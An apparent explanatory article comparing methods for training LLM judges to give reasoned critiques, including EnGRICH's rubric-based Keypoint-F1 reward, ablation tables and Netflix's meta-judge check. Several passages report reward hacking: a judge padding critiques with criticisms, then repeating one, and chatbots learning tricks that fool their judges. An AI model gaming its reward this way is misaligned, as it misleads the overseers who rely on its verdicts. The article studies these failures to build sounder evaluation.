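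RC-GRPO needs a human explanation for every training pair. RM-NLHF instead trains a scalar model to predict the critique reward on pairs that have only labels. This model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, so Wang, Wang and colleagues kept retraining it on fresh critiques. They found that rewarding critiques on the HelpSteer3 pairs alone worked worse than not rewarding critiques at all.

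### How EnGRICH extends 12,000 critiques to 60,000 pairs

EnGRICH trains a judge alongside a rubric generator and a verifier. The generator and verifier both start by imitating a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, through SFT. Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a reference rubric, and the generator learns to write such a rubric from the question and the two responses alone. Qwen3.7-Max also labels sample critiques, which the verifier uses to learn to mark each point of a rubric as matched, missing or incorrect.

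Reinforcement learning then follows the usual group method. The judge writes eight judgments of a pair, the generator writes a rubric, and the verifier compares each critique with it. If a critique matches m points, omits u and misstates e, Li and colleagues define

precision = m / (m + e) and recall = m / (m + u + e),

and combine them into a score called Keypoint-F1:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Misstating a point lowers q more than omitting it. A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so q = 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would raise q to 6/8, or 0.75, and getting it right would raise q to 8/9, or 0.89.

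A right verdict earns 1 + λq, a wrong one earns 0, and a badly formatted judgment earns −1. The λq term lets the judge learn even from pairs it always gets right. Suppose all eight judgments of the album pair correctly choose A, but four have a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67 and the other four only praise brevity and score 0. If the reward depended only on the verdict, all eight would earn 1 and none would have an advantage. With λ = 1, the first four earn 1.67 and the others earn 1, which gives advantages of +0.33 and −0.33.

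When all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge gets another attempt. EnGRICH picks one of the failed judgments and shows the judge its critique, the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the right answer. If the revised verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the original in the group. Con-J's hints served the same purpose but named the winner. Withholding the winner makes it harder for the judge to write a justification to fit a known answer, though not impossible, because the judge can always get the right verdict by switching. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't prove that the evidence in the critique improved.

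The rubric generator also keeps learning. On pairs with a human critique, it gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the reference rubric does, with right verdicts always above wrong ones. On the other 48,000 pairs, it is rewarded when its rubric gives higher scores to critiques with right verdicts. The human critiques shape the generator at the start, but on most pairs it then learns from ordinary preference labels. According to Li and colleagues, another 2026 method, Rubric-ARM, alternates between training a rubric generator and a judge using only such labels, and needs both models after training. EnGRICH needs only its judge once training ends.

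### EnGRICH compared with imitation and other rewards

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Training data | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on human critiques | 12,000 pairs | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO | About 25,000 (Qwen) or 19,000 (Gemma) preference pairs | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| GRPO on verdicts | 60,000 pairs | 65.9% | 67.4% |
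| RC-GRPO | 12,000 pairs | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 pairs | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 pairs | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored highest on every benchmark with both models, so its lead of about three points is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two methods that reward reasons did little better than GRPO on verdicts, or slightly worse, although their own papers reported gains. RC-GRPO's result is still respectable because it used a fifth of the data.

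SFT on human critiques did worst of all the training methods. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.3% to 46.2%, though it raised the larger model's from 44.1% to 52.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair to imitation, because SFT used only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. A developer could have had a strong teacher write critiques for the other 48,000 pairs and kept the critiques that agreed with the labels. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, SFT on filtered critiques matched GRPO.

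Li and colleagues also tested versions of the Gemma judge with parts of the method removed. Each average below covers the seven scores they list for that version. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose main arguments did not sufficiently match the human critique.

| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
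| No second attempts | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No reward for critiques | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Critiques supervised on the 12,000 pairs only | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator fixed after SFT | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The judge did no better than one trained by GRPO on verdicts (67.4%) when its rubric generator had only imitated the reference rubrics, or when EnGRICH supervised critiques only on the pairs that had human critiques. Most of EnGRICH's advantage thus depends on extending the rubrics to new pairs, guided by preference labels.

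Accuracy and critique quality both rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels.

The better judge also trained a better chatbot in a short run. After 100 steps of training against EnGRICH's judge, a 4-billion-parameter chatbot's score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training against the GRPO judge lowered it to 83.7%. In the study by researchers at Meta and Yale, however, chatbots took 700 to 1,000 steps to find the trick that fooled their judges, so a 100-step run is weak evidence of how well EnGRICH's judge would resist such tricks.

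### Netflix's check of reasons

A judge's reasons need to be sound when a company uses them to correct other text. In a post on 14 October 2026, Netflix described a judge for short, machine-written explanations of why a member might like a title. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of the post, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during a trial. When the judge rejects an explanation, its reasons go back to the model that wrote it, so if the rejection is right but the reason is wrong, the model fixes the wrong thing.

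Netflix therefore has people write a reason for every explanation they reject. When the judge rejects the same explanation, a second model, the meta-judge, compares the two reasons. A third model rewrites the judge's rubric to correct wrong verdicts and wrong reasons, while the judge's weights stay fixed. Netflix first compared the meta-judge with human raters and reports that they agreed on nearly all pairs of reasons.

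On two of the three required criteria, adjusting the rubric for reasons as well as verdicts made no difference, because the judge was already close to the maximum score. On the third, adjusting for verdicts alone made the judge worse with each round, while including reasons steadily improved it. FORSMILE gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear. The check also covers only rejections, so it would miss cases where the judge rightly approves an explanation but for a bad reason.

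Netflix still has at least three people review each of about 300 explanations every week. The reviewers found some that satisfied a criterion with one vague adjective, such as "exciting", and others that met every criterion but read like a jumble of words. These problems had not shown up in how often the judge's verdicts agreed with people's. A person has to approve each change to the rubric before the judge uses it.

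### Whether better critiques produce better verdicts

Every method here relies on a model to extract the reasons, compare them, or both. Comparison seems to be the easier task. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not. Without a human critique to refer to, GPT-5-mini agreed with 24 of the labels. When it compared each critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, it agreed with 42. This is good evidence that human critiques help, although an error rate of one in seven still leaves many errors for a judge to exploit.

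For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations by looking at each label and giving a reason to fit it. Lai and colleagues then counted judges as wrong when they gave a different reason, though there may be several good reasons to prefer a response. They reply that strong models rarely fail their check, which suggests that the right reason is usually clear. But strong models may agree with Gemini more than with people, since even the best model recovered only about 40% of the human reasons in the stricter test. Human explanations can be unreliable too, because people don't always know what caused their choices, but this matters less for training.

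Judges also learn to satisfy the checker without judging better. An early version of RM-NLHF rewarded recall, the share of human arguments that the judge mentioned, and the judge responded by listing as many criticisms as it could. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. When the score also counted precision, the judge eventually kept repeating the same criticism, and its verdicts got worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues fixed this by telling the checker to look for repetition.

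Keypoint-F1 has a similar gap, because its precision covers only the points in the rubric. A critique that matches all five points in a rubric and adds ten false claims about other matters still scores 1. EnGRICH's judge doesn't seem to have raised its score by writing more, since its judgments were about as long as those of the other trained judges.

Even a critique that looks honest may have little to do with the verdict. In EnGRICH's ablations, the version without a reward for critiques produced the least reliable critiques, yet its verdicts were more accurate than those of the version with a fixed rubric generator (68.2% against 66.7%). Critique quality and accuracy both improved in the full method, but training could have improved each separately.

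A more direct test would be to edit the critique before the judge gives its verdict. For the album pair, a researcher could replace "six is wrong" with "six is right", leave everything else unchanged, and let the judge finish. If the judge still chose A, the sentence that earned it credit for good reasoning probably did not decide the verdict.
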